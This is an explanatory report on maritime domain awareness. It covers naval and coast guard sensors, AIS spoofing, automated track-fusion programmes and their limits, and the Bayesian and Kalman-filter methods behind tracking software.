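# Automated maritime domain awareness: probabilistic fusion of naval sensor data and the human analyst

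## What maritime domain awareness is and how analysts build the picture

Maritime domain awareness (MDA) is knowledge of the vessels and activity at sea that could affect security, safety, the economy or the environment. Navies, coast guards and other services use it to decide where to send ships and aircraft and which vessels to board. For decades, watchstanders (the staff on duty in an operations centre) compared reports from radars, patrols and ships by hand, and intelligence analysts wrote up what the reports meant. Many of these services now use software for part of this work, combining reports by the rules of probability.

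Official definitions differ only a little. *Maritime Domain Awareness*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines it as "effective understanding" of anything at sea that could affect those four interests. The *National Maritime Domain Awareness Plan* (2025), from NMIO, the American government's maritime intelligence-integration office, uses almost the same words and covers people, cargo and infrastructure as well as vessels. Transport Canada's *Maritime Domain Awareness* sets a standard that is easier to check, "true and timely information". The IMO also divides the subject into knowing the current situation, the possible threats, and which of one's own patrol boats and aircraft are free to respond.

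Different users need to know different things about the same stretch of water. Adams, Nash and Andrews, in *For Your Situational Awareness*, list the policing work that states do at sea: watching merchant shipping, fish stocks, oil and gas platforms and warships, and looking for smuggled goods and trafficked people. A fisheries service cares about boats that a destroyer captain would treat as clutter. There are an estimated 4.6 million fishing vessels in the world, 3.5 million of them in the Indo-Pacific, and illegal fishing accounts for more than 15% of the world's wild catch. Customs officers care about cargo and ownership, which radar cannot measure. Even within the US Navy, priorities differ by fleet: drug and weapons trafficking around South America, piracy and illegal fishing off Africa, and Chinese activity in the South China Sea.

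### Contacts, tracks and the shared picture

A contact is one detection of an object by one sensor at one time, such as a radar echo, a ship in a satellite photograph or a lookout's sighting. A track is the estimated position, movement and identity of one object, built from successive contacts. The common operational picture is the shared display of tracks that a headquarters and its ships work from. Some navies keep a separate "recognised maritime picture", which shows vessels and what they appear to be doing. They add their own forces and plans to it to make the common operational picture.

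A track is an estimate. Its position can be wrong, and one ship may appear as two tracks or two ships as one. In *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff allow an "emitter location" alone, the place a radio signal seems to come from, to count as a track. Deciding which contacts come from the same object is called data association, or correlation in the Joint Chiefs' terminology.

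Tracks also go stale, so the same instruction sets desired limits on the age of a surface ship's last report: 15 minutes for a friendly vessel, six hours for a neutral or unknown one, and 24 hours for a suspect or hostile one. The limit is shortest for friendly ships because they report their own positions and hostile ships do not. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers 90 nautical miles in six hours and 360 in a day, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn operators to read an old symbol as a last report from "the general vicinity".

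### What each source measures, and what it misses

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is the richest source of data and among the easiest to falsify. It began as a way to help ships avoid collisions. A transponder broadcasts the ship's identity, type, position, course and speed by radio to anyone in range. Since December 2004, the IMO has required it on all passenger ships, on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and on cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic ones. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Types Of Automatic Identification Systems*, a ship with the full (Class A) equipment sends its position every 2 to 10 seconds under way and at least every three minutes at anchor. The cheaper Class B sets transmit less often and with less power.

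AIS misses small craft that are not required to carry it and ships that switch it off. It also misses ships beyond the range of shore receivers, although satellites now pick up many of those. In *A Concept of Operations for an Unclassified Common Operational Picture*, US Navy officers Wreski and Lavoie (2017) note that captains often switch off AIS in pirate waters to protect their crews. A dark vessel, meaning one that broadcasts no AIS or false AIS, may therefore not be breaking any law.

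False data is the harder problem because it looks like good data. On 27 August 2026 the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop transmitted one position near the Bosporus and another about 800 kilometres away along the Turkish coast. In FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), analysts attribute such behaviour to Western sanctions and Ukrainian drone attacks. A crew can also broadcast a false position unknowingly, because AIS repeats the position from the ship's satellite-navigation receiver, and a hostile transmitter can feed that receiver false signals. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports that a Georgia Tech study of 367,000 ships found 22 hot spots of this kind of spoofing. In *367,000-Ship Study Finds Global GPS Spoofing, Red Sea Activity Before Grounding*, Waqas (2026) reported that spoofing affected the Red Sea months before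 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025.

Two other systems also depend on the ship's cooperation. Under Long-Range Identification and Tracking, larger ships on international voyages send their identity and position by satellite to their flag state four times a day. The U.S. Coast Guard's rule, *Long Range Identification and Tracking of Ships* (2008), lists comparing these reports with other sources to find anomalies as one of its purposes. Vessel monitoring systems similarly report fishing boats' positions to regulators about once an hour, and more often near protected waters. Both systems are harder to tamper with than AIS, but they report far too rarely to follow a ship through a crowded strait.

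Coastal and shipborne radar can detect a vessel without its cooperation. It measures the distance and bearing of whatever reflects its pulses, updating every few seconds as the antenna turns. It does not give a vessel's name, and the curve of the earth limits its range. In ordinary conditions, the radar horizon in nautical miles is roughly 2.2 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's height and the target's height in metres. An antenna 50 metres up can see a 30-metre superstructure at about 28 miles and a boat standing two metres out of the water at about 19. A small wooden boat often disappears among the echoes from the waves at much shorter range.

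Satellites can observe ships beyond the horizon of ship and shore sensors, but only at intervals. Synthetic aperture radar, which assembles an image from echoes gathered along the satellite's path, works at night and through cloud. It shows where an object is and possibly which way it is moving. Optical images can reveal a ship's type and sometimes its identity, but only in daylight and clear weather. An image of Scarborough Shoal that Wreski and Lavoie gathered for a trial in the South China Sea had cloud over it. Both kinds of image come from a single pass and reach an analyst hours later, even with streamlined processing. A ship doing 12 knots travels 12 nautical miles for every hour of delay.

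Receivers on satellites, aircraft, ships and shore pick up radar pulses and radio transmissions. The pattern of the pulses shows what kind of radar sent them, and bearings from several receivers give a position. This works only when a ship transmits with a receiver in view. Many merchant ships carry the same few models of navigation radar, so the radar type alone may do little to identify a ship.

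Sonar matters most for detecting things underwater. The US Navy laid its first listening array on the seabed off Eleuthera, in the Bahamas, in 1952. According to Grey Dynamics' *U.S. Ocean Surveillance Systems*, shore stations turned the low-frequency noise into charts in which operators could pick out a submarine's sound signature. These arrays listen continuously, but a single one gives a direction more readily than a distance, and noise from passing merchant ships can mask a quiet submarine.

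Human reports make up the rest. They include sightings by patrol crews, calls from fishermen, notes from port agents and intelligence from informers. An analyst can learn who owns the cargo or what the master plans to do only from these reports. They arrive irregularly, late and in free text. The Joint Chiefs rank manual entry as the least preferred way to update the picture because it is slow and requires many people.

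### One watch

In an invented but ordinary case, a coastal radar detects an unidentified contact at 02:10, heading south-west at about 12 knots. The watchstander finds three candidates nearby on the display: a tanker whose AIS signal stopped at 01:30, a trawler that last reported at 01:15, and an unnamed detection from a satellite pass the previous evening. The tanker was heading south-west at 12 knots, so it should have travelled eight miles in the forty minutes since its last signal. The new contact is about a mile from that expected position. The watchstander judges by eye that the two are the same ship and adds the contact to the tanker's track.

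Analysts next check the ship's name. Another headquarters may list the same ship under a former name, or a second feed may have produced a duplicate. Software merges some duplicates automatically when two feeds report the same track, and people resolve the rest by checking them against situation reports. The Joint Chiefs allow only the authority that reported a track to merge or delete it, unless a senior track manager has enough information to show that the track is wrong. Maintaining the tracks takes a lot of work. Wreski and Lavoie describe the US Navy's main display system as having more than 75 inputs that it does not always combine, so one vessel can show up as several.

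The watch officer then asks an analyst why the tanker went silent. The analyst looks up its owner and past voyages, and writes a short assessment that the ship probably went silent to transfer cargo and that a patrol aircraft should look at first light. At the US Seventh Fleet, which covers the western Pacific, Wreski and Lavoie found staff doing this work across separate computer systems, tracking it in spreadsheets and uploading results by hand to a classified network. Even open-source information took on the network's classification once uploaded, and an ally could see it only after a release procedure. Wreski and Lavoie wrote in 2017 to argue for a replacement, and they admitted that they lacked experience at that level of command, but the Joint Chiefs' rules describe the same manual steps.

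This analyst workflow loses information when the watchstander matches the contact to a ship. The watchstander may have been nearly certain or may have picked the most likely of three candidates, but the display shows one tanker either way. An analyst who writes "probably" an hour later is describing the ship's purpose and has no record of how doubtful the match was.

### Three jobs under one word

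People in this field use "fusion" for nearly all of the above, which causes a good deal of misunderstanding. The Joint Chiefs' glossary alone gives two meanings: adding data to refine tracks that software has already matched, and examining all sources of intelligence to reach a complete assessment of an activity. It helps to separate three jobs.

Locating an object means estimating where it is and how it is moving. Errors come in miles, and the next contact usually exposes them.

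Identifying a contact means deciding which ship, or which kind of ship, it is. An analyst can be wrong about this for days, until somebody photographs the hull or boards the vessel.

Judging intent means deciding whether a ship is trading, fishing, smuggling or preparing an attack. Van den Broek, Neef and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch institute, treat this as the hard part. In *Improving Maritime Situational Awareness by Fusing Sensor Information and Intelligence*, they point out that pirates and smugglers hide among ferries, trawlers and pleasure boats. An analyst can define normal activity and look for departures from it, or look for signs of a particular threat, such as a cargo ship heading for a harbour other than the destination in its AIS message. Analysts can rarely confirm their judgments, since a smuggler who was never caught leaves the same record as an honest ship that was never boarded.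 Evidence that a person or a program locates ships well is therefore weak evidence that either judges intent well.

### Bayes' rule

Probabilistic fusion uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible explanation as new reports arrive. For each explanation, the rule multiplies the prior, which is how probable the explanation was before the report, by the likelihood, which is how probable the report would be if the explanation were true. Rescaling the products so that they add up to one gives the updated, or posterior, probabilities.

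With two explanations, odds make the arithmetic easier:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose that, of the unlit boats in some area, one is a smuggler for every twenty that are fishing, and that smugglers meet another boat at sea on 60% of nights and fishermen on 6%. A patrol reports such a meeting:

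The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.06 = 10. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:20 by 10 gives new odds of 10:20, or 1:2, which is a probability of one in three.

Even if a report is ten times more likely when a boat is smuggling than when it is fishing, the boat is still probably fishing if fishing boats outnumber smugglers by much more than ten to one. People who look only at how suspicious the behaviour is tend to miss this. A second report multiplies the odds again if it adds new information, but two messages that trace back to the same AIS broadcast should count once.

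In principle the same rule serves all three jobs, but its inputs are much better for some than for others. Engineers can measure a radar's errors by pointing it at a ship whose position they know. Nobody has a comparable supply of confirmed smugglers, and van den Broek and colleagues concede that security operations may not yield enough data to estimate the numbers with sufficient certainty. A program will still produce a confidence score, but the score is a true probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that claims to which the program gives 70% turn out true about 70% of the time.

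### From surveillance centres to satellites

The manual workflow took its modern shape in the Cold War. Until the late 1960s, staff on Pentagon watch floors and analysts in Maryland did most of the US Navy's operational intelligence work. In 1970 the Navy opened a centre at Rota, Spain, that combined the positions of Soviet, American, allied and merchant ships for the fleet in the Mediterranean. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how this became a worldwide network in 1972, with another post in Japan, centres in London, Pearl Harbor and Norfolk, and a hub in Suitland, Maryland. Computers were used from the start, and automated data processing let the larger ships do some of the analysis on board.

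The Navy flew the first satellites for gathering electronic intelligence in the early 1960s, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, and in the 1970s it helped develop a new series, White Cloud, to monitor naval vessels on the high seas.

The network located Soviet ships very well, but American admirals misread what those ships were for. Most assumed that in a war the Soviet navy would come out to cut the Atlantic sea lanes, as Germany's had tried to do. From the late 1960s a few analysts, reading Soviet naval writings and studying exercises and shipbuilding, argued that it planned to stay near home and guard its missile submarines. The Navy's leaders accepted this only around 1981, after secret sources inside the Soviet leadership confirmed it. Ford and Rosenberg quote Admiral David Jeremiah describing the old assumption as "everybody looks like me". In Bayesian terms, the admirals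 had taken their prior from their own navy. This account rests on interviews with participants and on declassified papers. Much of the secret evidence remains classified, so outsiders cannot check how strong the confirmation was.

Merchant shipping became easy to follow only with AIS. In the 1990s Britain, Panama and Sweden each tried their own automatic reporting schemes, which were incompatible with one another, and in 2000 the IMO adopted a single global standard. The US Coast Guard now runs more than 130 shore stations that collect over 120 million AIS messages a day. Commercial satellites followed. By 2016 there were 1,381 working satellites of all kinds, 39% more than in 2011. In 2014 the American government, under pressure from companies that feared losing customers to foreign rivals, let them sell images with a resolution of 25 centimetres. The satellite operator DigitalGlobe said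 this was fine enough to tell the make of a car.

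## Why navies and coast guards are automating the work

Officials rarely set out the whole case for automating this work in one place. It has five premises, which navies, coast guards and their suppliers tend to argue separately:

1. Sensors now deliver more data than analysts can combine in time.
2. Software combines the same evidence more accurately than analysts do.
3. Commanders can trust the software's probabilities in real conditions as well as in tests.
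4. Commanders decide better when they have those probabilities.
5. Somebody still answers for the result.

If all five premises hold, a service should let software combine the reports and leave people to act on the result. But any one premise can fail while the others hold. For example, a program might match contacts to ships better than any analyst, yet assign 95% probability to matches that are right only 70% of the time. Or its probabilities might be accurate, but a commander might ignore them.

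Overload affects how good the software has to be, though it does not by itself justify using software, since a service with too much data could also hire more analysts or collect less. A program has to do better than the analyst if an analyst would otherwise have studied the report, but even a fairly poor program is an improvement if nobody would have looked at it, provided its false alarms do not take up too much of the watch's time. Overload comes first because it sets the standard by which later sections test premises 2 to 5.

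### How heavy the load is

The US Navy made the case for automation most directly in a June 2026 call for research proposals, listed on the government contracts site HigherGov as *Predictive Movement for Object Oriented Tracking*. The Navy's Maritime Targeting Cell takes in data from satellites and other sensors. Its staff have to track American, allied, commercial and hostile ships, submarines, underwater drones and aircraft worldwide, mostly by hand. The Navy writes that these methods "simply cannot scale", and that staff who cannot tell which objects need attention first may overlook a critical threat.

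The Navy makes this claim to justify a purchase it wants to make. It gives no count of tracks, staff or missed threats, so outsiders need other evidence to check the claim.

The US Coast Guard's shore stations receive about 1,400 AIS messages a second, but this volume is a poor guide to how much work people have to do. Software uses the ship's identity number in each message to attach it to a track, so nobody reads the messages one by one. People spend their time on the ships that send no message or a false one.

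In crowded parts of the western Pacific, a single surveillance aircraft may be tracking several thousand vessels, according to HigherGov's *Resource Manager Enhancements for Automated Maritime Mission Prosecution*, a Navy research topic from December 2024. As a rough estimate, if an aircraft is tracking 3,000 vessels and a tenth of them are dark, there are 300 dark ships to follow. Meeting the Joint Chiefs' six-hour limit for neutral or unknown ships means matching a fresh contact to each of them every six hours, or 50 an hour. At three minutes a match, that would keep two or three people busy without a break. If half the ships were dark, matching 250 an hour would take about a dozen people on every watch.

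The three-minute figure is a guess, and checking one ship's former names could take far longer. Still, the workload depends mainly on the number of silent ships and less on total traffic, although crowding makes each new contact harder to match because there are more candidates.

A large headquarters could probably find a dozen people, but the Navy expects the number of silent ships to jump in a crisis, because ships cut their radio transmissions when tension rises and an enemy may jam AIS reception. A staff that copes in peacetime could then fall behind within hours. This seems a better argument for the premise than the complaint about volume, but it also points to a weakness in the software, which loses the same signals.

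Radar time is also limited. A patrol aircraft can classify a ship by switching its radar to inverse synthetic aperture mode, which uses the ship's own motion to build an image of its profile. Each image takes 15 to 30 seconds, so imaging 3,000 ships one after another would take 12.5 to 25 hours. That is longer than a normal crewed patrol flight, and a ship doing 12 knots would cover 150 to 300 nautical miles in that time. The Navy therefore wants usable images from snapshots of about one second, which would cut the total to about 50 minutes. At a minimum, it expects a snapshot to show the ship's length and the general shape of its upper works, enough to pick out a possible warship, but it would like to be able to identify the class.

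Software can help by choosing which ships to examine, but it can do little about the angle from which the radar views them. When a ship is broadside to the radar, its image has almost no depth, according to Navy SBIR's *All-Aspect Maritime Automatic Target Recognition*, and flying to a better position takes time or is blocked by closed airspace. One alternative is to look for the ship's rotating radar antennas, which are visible from most angles and are much larger on warships than on merchant ships.

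The third shortage is attention. In HigherGov's *Anomalous Behavior Detection and Alerting for Congested Maritime Environments* (another Navy topic from June 2026), the Navy describes crews who grow tired and miss warning signs because they must watch dense traffic throughout a transit. A crew new to an area may also not know what normal traffic there looks like. Adding people helps less with this than with a backlog, since a second tired watchstander may miss the same boat.

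The Navy wants software that learns the usual traffic, flags departures from it, and gives a reason and a confidence assessment with every alert. It also wants the system to work without large stores of past traffic data on board. These demands are hard to meet together, because the less past data the software holds, the more harmless but unusual behavior it is likely to flag.

The supply of data will keep growing. *Enabling Maritime Domain Awareness with Next-Gen SAR Systems*, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, forecasts an unprecedented number of commercial radar satellites and calls for new methods of collecting and processing their data. Overall, premise 1 looks sound for crowded waters where many ships are silent, and for a headquarters that has to watch the whole world. Nobody has shown that it holds for a coastguard station on a quiet shore.

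### Cables, tankers and blockades

Detecting suspicious ships quickly has become more valuable because ships are suspected of damaging undersea cables. In December 2024 Finland seized the tanker Eagle S, which it suspected of dragging its anchor for nearly 100 kilometres and breaking the Estlink 2 power cable to Estonia. A month earlier, two fibre-optic cables in the Baltic were damaged, possibly by a Chinese-flagged ship dragging its anchor. *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia's shadow fleet* (Ruitenberg, 2025) describes both incidents. At eight knots, a ship takes more than six hours to drag an anchor 100 kilometres. A watch that notices in the first hour can still call the ship or send a patrol boat, but by the next morning an analyst can only reconstruct the track as evidence for a prosecution.

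The Eagle S belonged to Russia's "shadow fleet", the often poorly maintained ships that the country uses to get round sanctions. S&P Global estimated in April 2024 that 591 tankers in this fleet were carrying Russian oil, a third more than in March 2023. The estimate covers only ships that have already been identified, so it does not show how many vessels go untracked. Most fishing vessels are too small for the international AIS rule, so a system that flagged every vessel without an AIS signal would overwhelm its users with alerts.

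*U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to 'fingerprint' dark fleets in the Pacific* (Vincent, 2026) reports that American forces have been monitoring, boarding and seizing stateless or dark oil tankers in the Caribbean, the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean. The US government has also shown that it is willing to enforce regional blockades, and its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that shadow vessels are subject to search by special operations teams or seizure by force. To board a tanker during a blockade, a watch officer has to know that it is the specific ship on the list, whereas protecting a cable only requires knowing that some ship above it is behaving badly. Identifying a tanker is difficult because the crews often broadcast a false position or name.

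In November 2025, the US Coast Guard asked industry for technology that would give every unit the same picture and shorten the time between noticing something and acting on it, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Wants Maritime Domain Dominance* (2025).

Other states can fuse data too. Chinese firms combine open ship, flight and satellite data to follow American warships, though analysts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* suspect the firms overstate what they can do.

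### Systems in use

Press coverage often doesn't distinguish systems in daily use from prototypes and requests for systems that nobody has built. Fewer systems are in daily use than the announcements suggest.

PROTEUS, a Naval Research Laboratory system, merges ship data from many sources and lets users search for vessels by criteria they set, so much of the judgment about what looks suspicious stays with them. The laboratory offers it for work such as catching smugglers and protecting the environment. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Lab's PROTEUS Provides AI-Powered Maritime Awareness*, Alan Hope, who heads the branch responsible for the system, presents it as an aid to analysts and says the agencies using it include Homeland Security Investigations and the US Maritime Administration.

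*How the Coast Guard is transforming data into action at sea* (Remmers and Nasitka, 2025) describes two tools that the US Coast Guard relies on. Minotaur collects and correlates detections from Coast Guard aircraft, a handful of cutters and the national AIS network. Sextant puts tracks, weather and intelligence on one map. In one example, a foreign fishing vessel off Alaska has sent no AIS signal for 48 hours, and a satellite image shows a similar-looking vessel heading for American fishing grounds. Software alerts the command centre, which sends the position straight to a cutter's display.

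This is the same problem as matching a silent tanker to a radar contact, and the match is based on resemblance. The cutter's crew will soon find out whether it was right. Nasitka manages the programme that will absorb both tools, so he has a reason to choose flattering examples, but he is frank about gaps. In July 2025, for example, engineers were still prototyping a link between aircraft that carry Minotaur and cutters that carry Sextant.

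Nordic Warden, which the British run for a partnership of ten northern European countries called the Joint Expeditionary Force, comes closest to automating a judgment of intent. It uses AIS and other data to calculate a risk for every vessel that enters one of 22 areas, including parts of the English Channel, the North Sea and the Baltic. Staff have registered known shadow-fleet ships in advance, which is rather like giving those ships a higher prior probability. When the system finds a potential risk, the force tracks the ship in real time from its headquarters near London and warns its members and NATO. The force tested the system in summer 2024 and activated it around New Year 2025.

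John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, said the system let a small number of people and ships watch large areas. That may well be true, but Ruitenberg reports no figures for warnings, false alarms or ships stopped. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the score identifies dangerous ships or simply flags Russian ones.

Vantor, the American satellite company formerly called Maxar, says its product Maritime Sentry already has government and private customers. It combines radar and optical satellite images with AIS and with what the company calls vessel fingerprinting, which records a ship's distinguishing features and uses them to connect sightings over time. This matters for the blockade problem because a crew can change the name a ship broadcasts within a minute but needs a shipyard to change its shape. On 1 September 2026 Vantor (2026) announced a contract with the Naval Information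 Warfare Center Pacific, a US Navy technical centre, to supply detections, images and data for work with the Indian Navy and other partners in the region. A Vantor executive confirmed to DefenseScoop that the company has not disclosed the price.

### Prototypes, orders and requests

NATO's research centre in Italy, the CMRE, is at the testing stage. Its *Data Knowledge and Operational Effectiveness* (2026) reports the first sea trials, in September 2025, of a system that detects and tracks ships from their underwater noise. The centre has also improved MARITRAC, a tool that sorts suspicious ship movements from ordinary ones, so that it raises fewer false alarms, though the publication does not say how many fewer. Its researchers are also trying to tell in real time, from occasional AIS reports, whether a ship near a cable might be dragging its anchor. This is difficult because a dragging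 ship may differ from a slow one only by small changes in speed and heading, which infrequent reports can miss.

The US Navy has had its own prototype, MSA-DARK, for some years. It gave a small company, PMAT, a design contract in 2020 and a second contract in 2021 to build this set of models, which combine commercial and Navy data and raise alerts about events at sea. Navy STP (2026), a Navy programme that helps small firms move research into service, describes it as a robust set of algorithms. MSA-DARK is still some way from being in use on every watch floor.

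In October 2026 the US Navy gave Applied Intuition a production contract to fit detection software on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers (Naval Today, *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech*, 2026). The software will use shipboard cameras and infrared sensors to detect, follow and classify nearby vessels, and will warn the bridge when one is on a dangerous course. An earlier prototype only collected data to train the models, gathering thousands of hours of it.

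Much of this is a collision-avoidance aid and covers only what a camera can see from the ship. The system's records may be more useful for the wider picture, because it logs each surface contact in a machine-readable form, while sailors now copy out paper logs by hand. This would reduce the copying, but someone ashore would have to combine the new data from every destroyer. Engineers will also update the models over the air between port visits, so anyone investigating a bad identification will need to know which version was running at the time.

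Coastal Sentinel is the most ambitious of these projects and among the least finished. It is the US Coast Guard's planned replacement for sensors and command systems that the service calls obsolete and poorly connected to those of other agencies. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coastal Sentinel*, development of the first phase begins at Sector San Diego in fiscal year 2027, which started in October 2026, and other districts will follow. The service will buy the system as smaller programmes for sensors, communications, computing and networks to avoid depending on a single supplier.

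The U.S. Coast Guard expects automation to plot contacts, spot threats, translate radio calls, take the watch's notes and put drone, radar and camera feeds on one display. Some of this is clerical work, and a watchstander who no longer types up every call has more time to look at the sea. Spotting threats is a much more ambitious goal.

SAILS, short for Situational Awareness by Intelligent Learning Systems, began as a request. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued it in May 2025 on behalf of the Navy's maritime operations centres, the headquarters from which fleets run their forces. DefenseScoop's *DIU helping Navy get new AI capabilities for maritime operations centers* sets out what the Navy wants:

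- a confidence score on each track
- alerts when a score crosses a threshold
- advice on where to send satellites, aircraft and ships, taking account of how reliable each sensor is and how many watchstanders are free
- models that users can adjust in plain English and whose reasoning they can follow

Of all the programmes here, SAILS is the closest to premises 3 and 4, because its users would act directly on the scores. An alert set at 80% is of little use if the scores are not calibrated. Because users could also adjust the models, two centres with different settings could give the same ship different scores, and neither could explain the difference without a record of who changed what.

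The Maritime Targeting Cell's June 2026 request is at an even earlier stage. The Navy wants to add sensors without adding staff in proportion. It is asking for software that tracks objects, predicts where they will go, detects changes and ranks them so that analysts see the most important first. Small firms had until 22 July to respond, and the first contracts pay for six months of concepts and simulations.

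The Navy says it will score the results on accuracy, precision (how many of the software's identifications are right), recall (how many of the real objects it finds), a combination of precision and recall, processing time, and the rates of false alarms and misses. It does not list calibration, so a program could do well on all of these measures while its stated probabilities were badly wrong, and that error would carry over into a ranking by predicted threat.

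### What fusion does not cure

Buyers describe several shortages that fusion cannot fix, the first of which is coverage. In its request to industry, quoted in gCaptain's *Coast Guard Launches Ambitious Bid for 'Maritime Domain Dominance' Tech*, the US Coast Guard cites more than 95,000 miles of coastline and four million square miles of sea, and asks for persistent watch from space, the air, the surface and below it. If no sensor has detected a boat, there are no reports of it to fuse. The service has therefore also hired Saildrone to deploy 16 of its uncrewed vessels in the Northeast and the Great Lakes under a $15.5 million contract.

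A coast guard with a better picture of ship traffic still needs a cutter close enough to reach the ships it finds. The U.S. Coast Guard has obligated more than $13 billion for new equipment, with icebreakers and helicopters prominent alongside command systems.

Staffing is a more complicated reason to automate. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *FD2028 Initial Update Report* (2026), the service now has a surplus of junior enlisted members and hopes to grow by more than 15,000. That weakens the argument that only software can absorb the work. But watch centres already rely mostly on junior staff, SIGNAL Media reported a Coast Guard speaker as saying at the WEST 2026 conference. The service may therefore be short of experience more than of people. Software might supply some of that experience, but the speaker worried that it would give junior staff more information than they could use.

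The same speaker wanted ships to correlate and reduce their sensor data before sending it ashore, because the links have limited bandwidth. This is sensible, but headquarters would then receive a conclusion while much of the evidence stayed on the ship.

Sharing data is another difficulty. Brian Campo, the Coast Guard's chief data and AI officer, told an online discussion in June 2026 that data is "the hardest part of just about anything we do", MeriTalk reports, and the service still struggles with old and disconnected systems. Sharing data between countries is harder. Eric Ang and Chong De Xian, writing in January 2026 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, find that Southeast Asian states are buying radars and vessel-monitoring systems but have not made AI analysis part of routine operations.

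They attribute much of the delay to institutional problems: overlapping agency mandates, patchy digital records, and governments' wariness of acting near a disputed border. They still favour adopting the software now, alongside the radars, because it would help operators decide what to check first. An earlier alert about a trawler is useful, but the hours saved can be lost if two agencies have to agree on who may board it.

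The weakest part of the case for premise 1 is the source of its evidence. The Navy describes the overload in solicitations for contracts to fix it. The account of Maritime Sentry comes from the executive who sells it. The praise for Coastal Sentinel, including "absolutely amazing", comes from Coast Guard officers who saw demonstrations of the system, whose first phase has barely begun. The claims may still be true, and people who stand watches probably know when they are swamped. But the services could settle much of the question from their own logs by counting how many unknown contacts went unmatched past the six-hour limit, on which watches, and how many of those later turned out to matter.

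## How software turns scattered reports into a track

Tracking software does the job that the watchstander did by eye with the silent tanker, but it attaches a margin of error to every step. When a new report arrives, the software goes through a cycle:

1. It moves each track forward to the time of the report and widens the margin of error, because the ship may have turned or changed speed since.
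2. It finds the contacts that lie close enough to each predicted position to be that ship.
3. It gives a probability to each possible match, and to the possibility that the sensor missed the ship.
4. It corrects the track with the matching contact and narrows the margin of error.

The software starts from the corrected track when it processes the next report. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (Soldi, Gaglione and colleagues, 2020) treats this cycle as repeated use of Bayes' rule. The predicted position is the prior, the contact supplies the likelihood, and the corrected track is the posterior.

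### The Kalman filter

Many trackers still use a method that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It stores two things about each ship. One is x, the best estimate of its position and velocity. The other is P, a table of variances and covariances, which records how uncertain each part of x is and how the errors go together. (A variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical size of an error.)

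The prediction step is:

x⁻ = F x

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F predicts the ship's new position by adding velocity multiplied by time to its old position. Q is the extra uncertainty from whatever the ship may have done in the meantime. The small minus sign marks a prediction, and ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns.

The update step brings in the contact, z:

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻)

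P = (I − K H) P⁻

H picks out the quantities that the sensor measures, which for a simple radar contact means position but not velocity. R is the variance of the sensor's error, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. z − H x⁻ is the gap between the contact and the prediction, and S is the expected variance of that gap. K, called the gain, sets how far the estimate moves towards the contact.

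The tanker that stopped reporting at 01:30 was making 12 knots, so by 02:10 it should be 8 miles further on. If the standard deviation is 1 mile for that prediction and half a mile for the radar, the gain is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A radar contact 9 miles along the course then gives a new estimate of 8 + 0.8 × (9 − 8) = 8.8 miles. The variance falls to 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.45 miles, which is smaller than that of either the prediction or the radar alone.

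The filter also raises its estimate of the tanker's speed, although the radar measured only position. A ship moving faster than expected would have gone further than expected, and P includes this correlation between speed and position.

With a precise sensor, R is small and the estimate moves most of the way to the contact. With a coarse sensor, the estimate moves only a little, but the contact still stops the margin of error from growing. Navy SBIR's *Big Data Analytics (BDA)* (2023) sought to exploit this for the US Navy by asking small firms for software to combine precise but brief data from aircraft with coarser, more persistent data from national systems, so that crews could follow dark vessels and ships with long gaps in their tracks. However, the formulas treat every contact as new evidence, and the Navy warned bidders about tracks that pass through other systems and return looking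 like new reports.

If ships and sensors behave linearly and all errors follow bell curves, the Kalman filter gives exactly the same answer as Bayes' rule. Real sensors often don't meet those conditions. A radio receiver that measures only a bearing, for instance, leaves a long thin wedge of possible positions. Engineers then use approximations, or replace the single estimate with a large set of sample ships, called particles, and give more weight to the samples that fit each new contact.

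Reports also arrive out of order. For example, a satellite image may reach the software hours after a more recent radar contact. *Upstream Data Fusion* (Newman and Mitzel, 2013) describes work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that combined a filter with a smoother so that a late image could still improve the track. A smoother is a calculation that revises earlier estimates using later data.

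### How far a silent ship can have gone

When a radar updates every few seconds, Q hardly matters. After nine hours of silence it matters more than anything else in the formulas.

The usual choice for Q is the near-constant velocity model. It starts from the ship's last known velocity and adds small random changes, with nothing to pull the ship back to its original speed. The changes pile up, and the variance of the position grows with the cube of time:

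variance = σ² t³ ÷ 3

Here t is the time since the last report and σ is the strength of the random changes. If t doubles, the variance becomes eight times as large.

Merchant ships do not wander like this. They generally hold a steady speed and course to save fuel, and return to it after a disturbance. Millefiori, Braca and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Vessel Kinematics Using a Stochastic Mean-Reverting Process for Long-Term Prediction*, therefore proposed the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, in which the velocity keeps returning to a cruising value at a rate γ. The variance of the position becomes:

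variance = (σ² ÷ γ³) × ½ (2γt + 4e^(−γt) − e^(−2γt) − 3)

For short gaps this is almost the same as σ²t³ ÷ 3, so the two models agree. For long gaps it approaches σ²t ÷ γ², which grows in proportion to time. The shift between the two happens after roughly 1 ÷ γ, the time a ship takes to recover from a disturbance.

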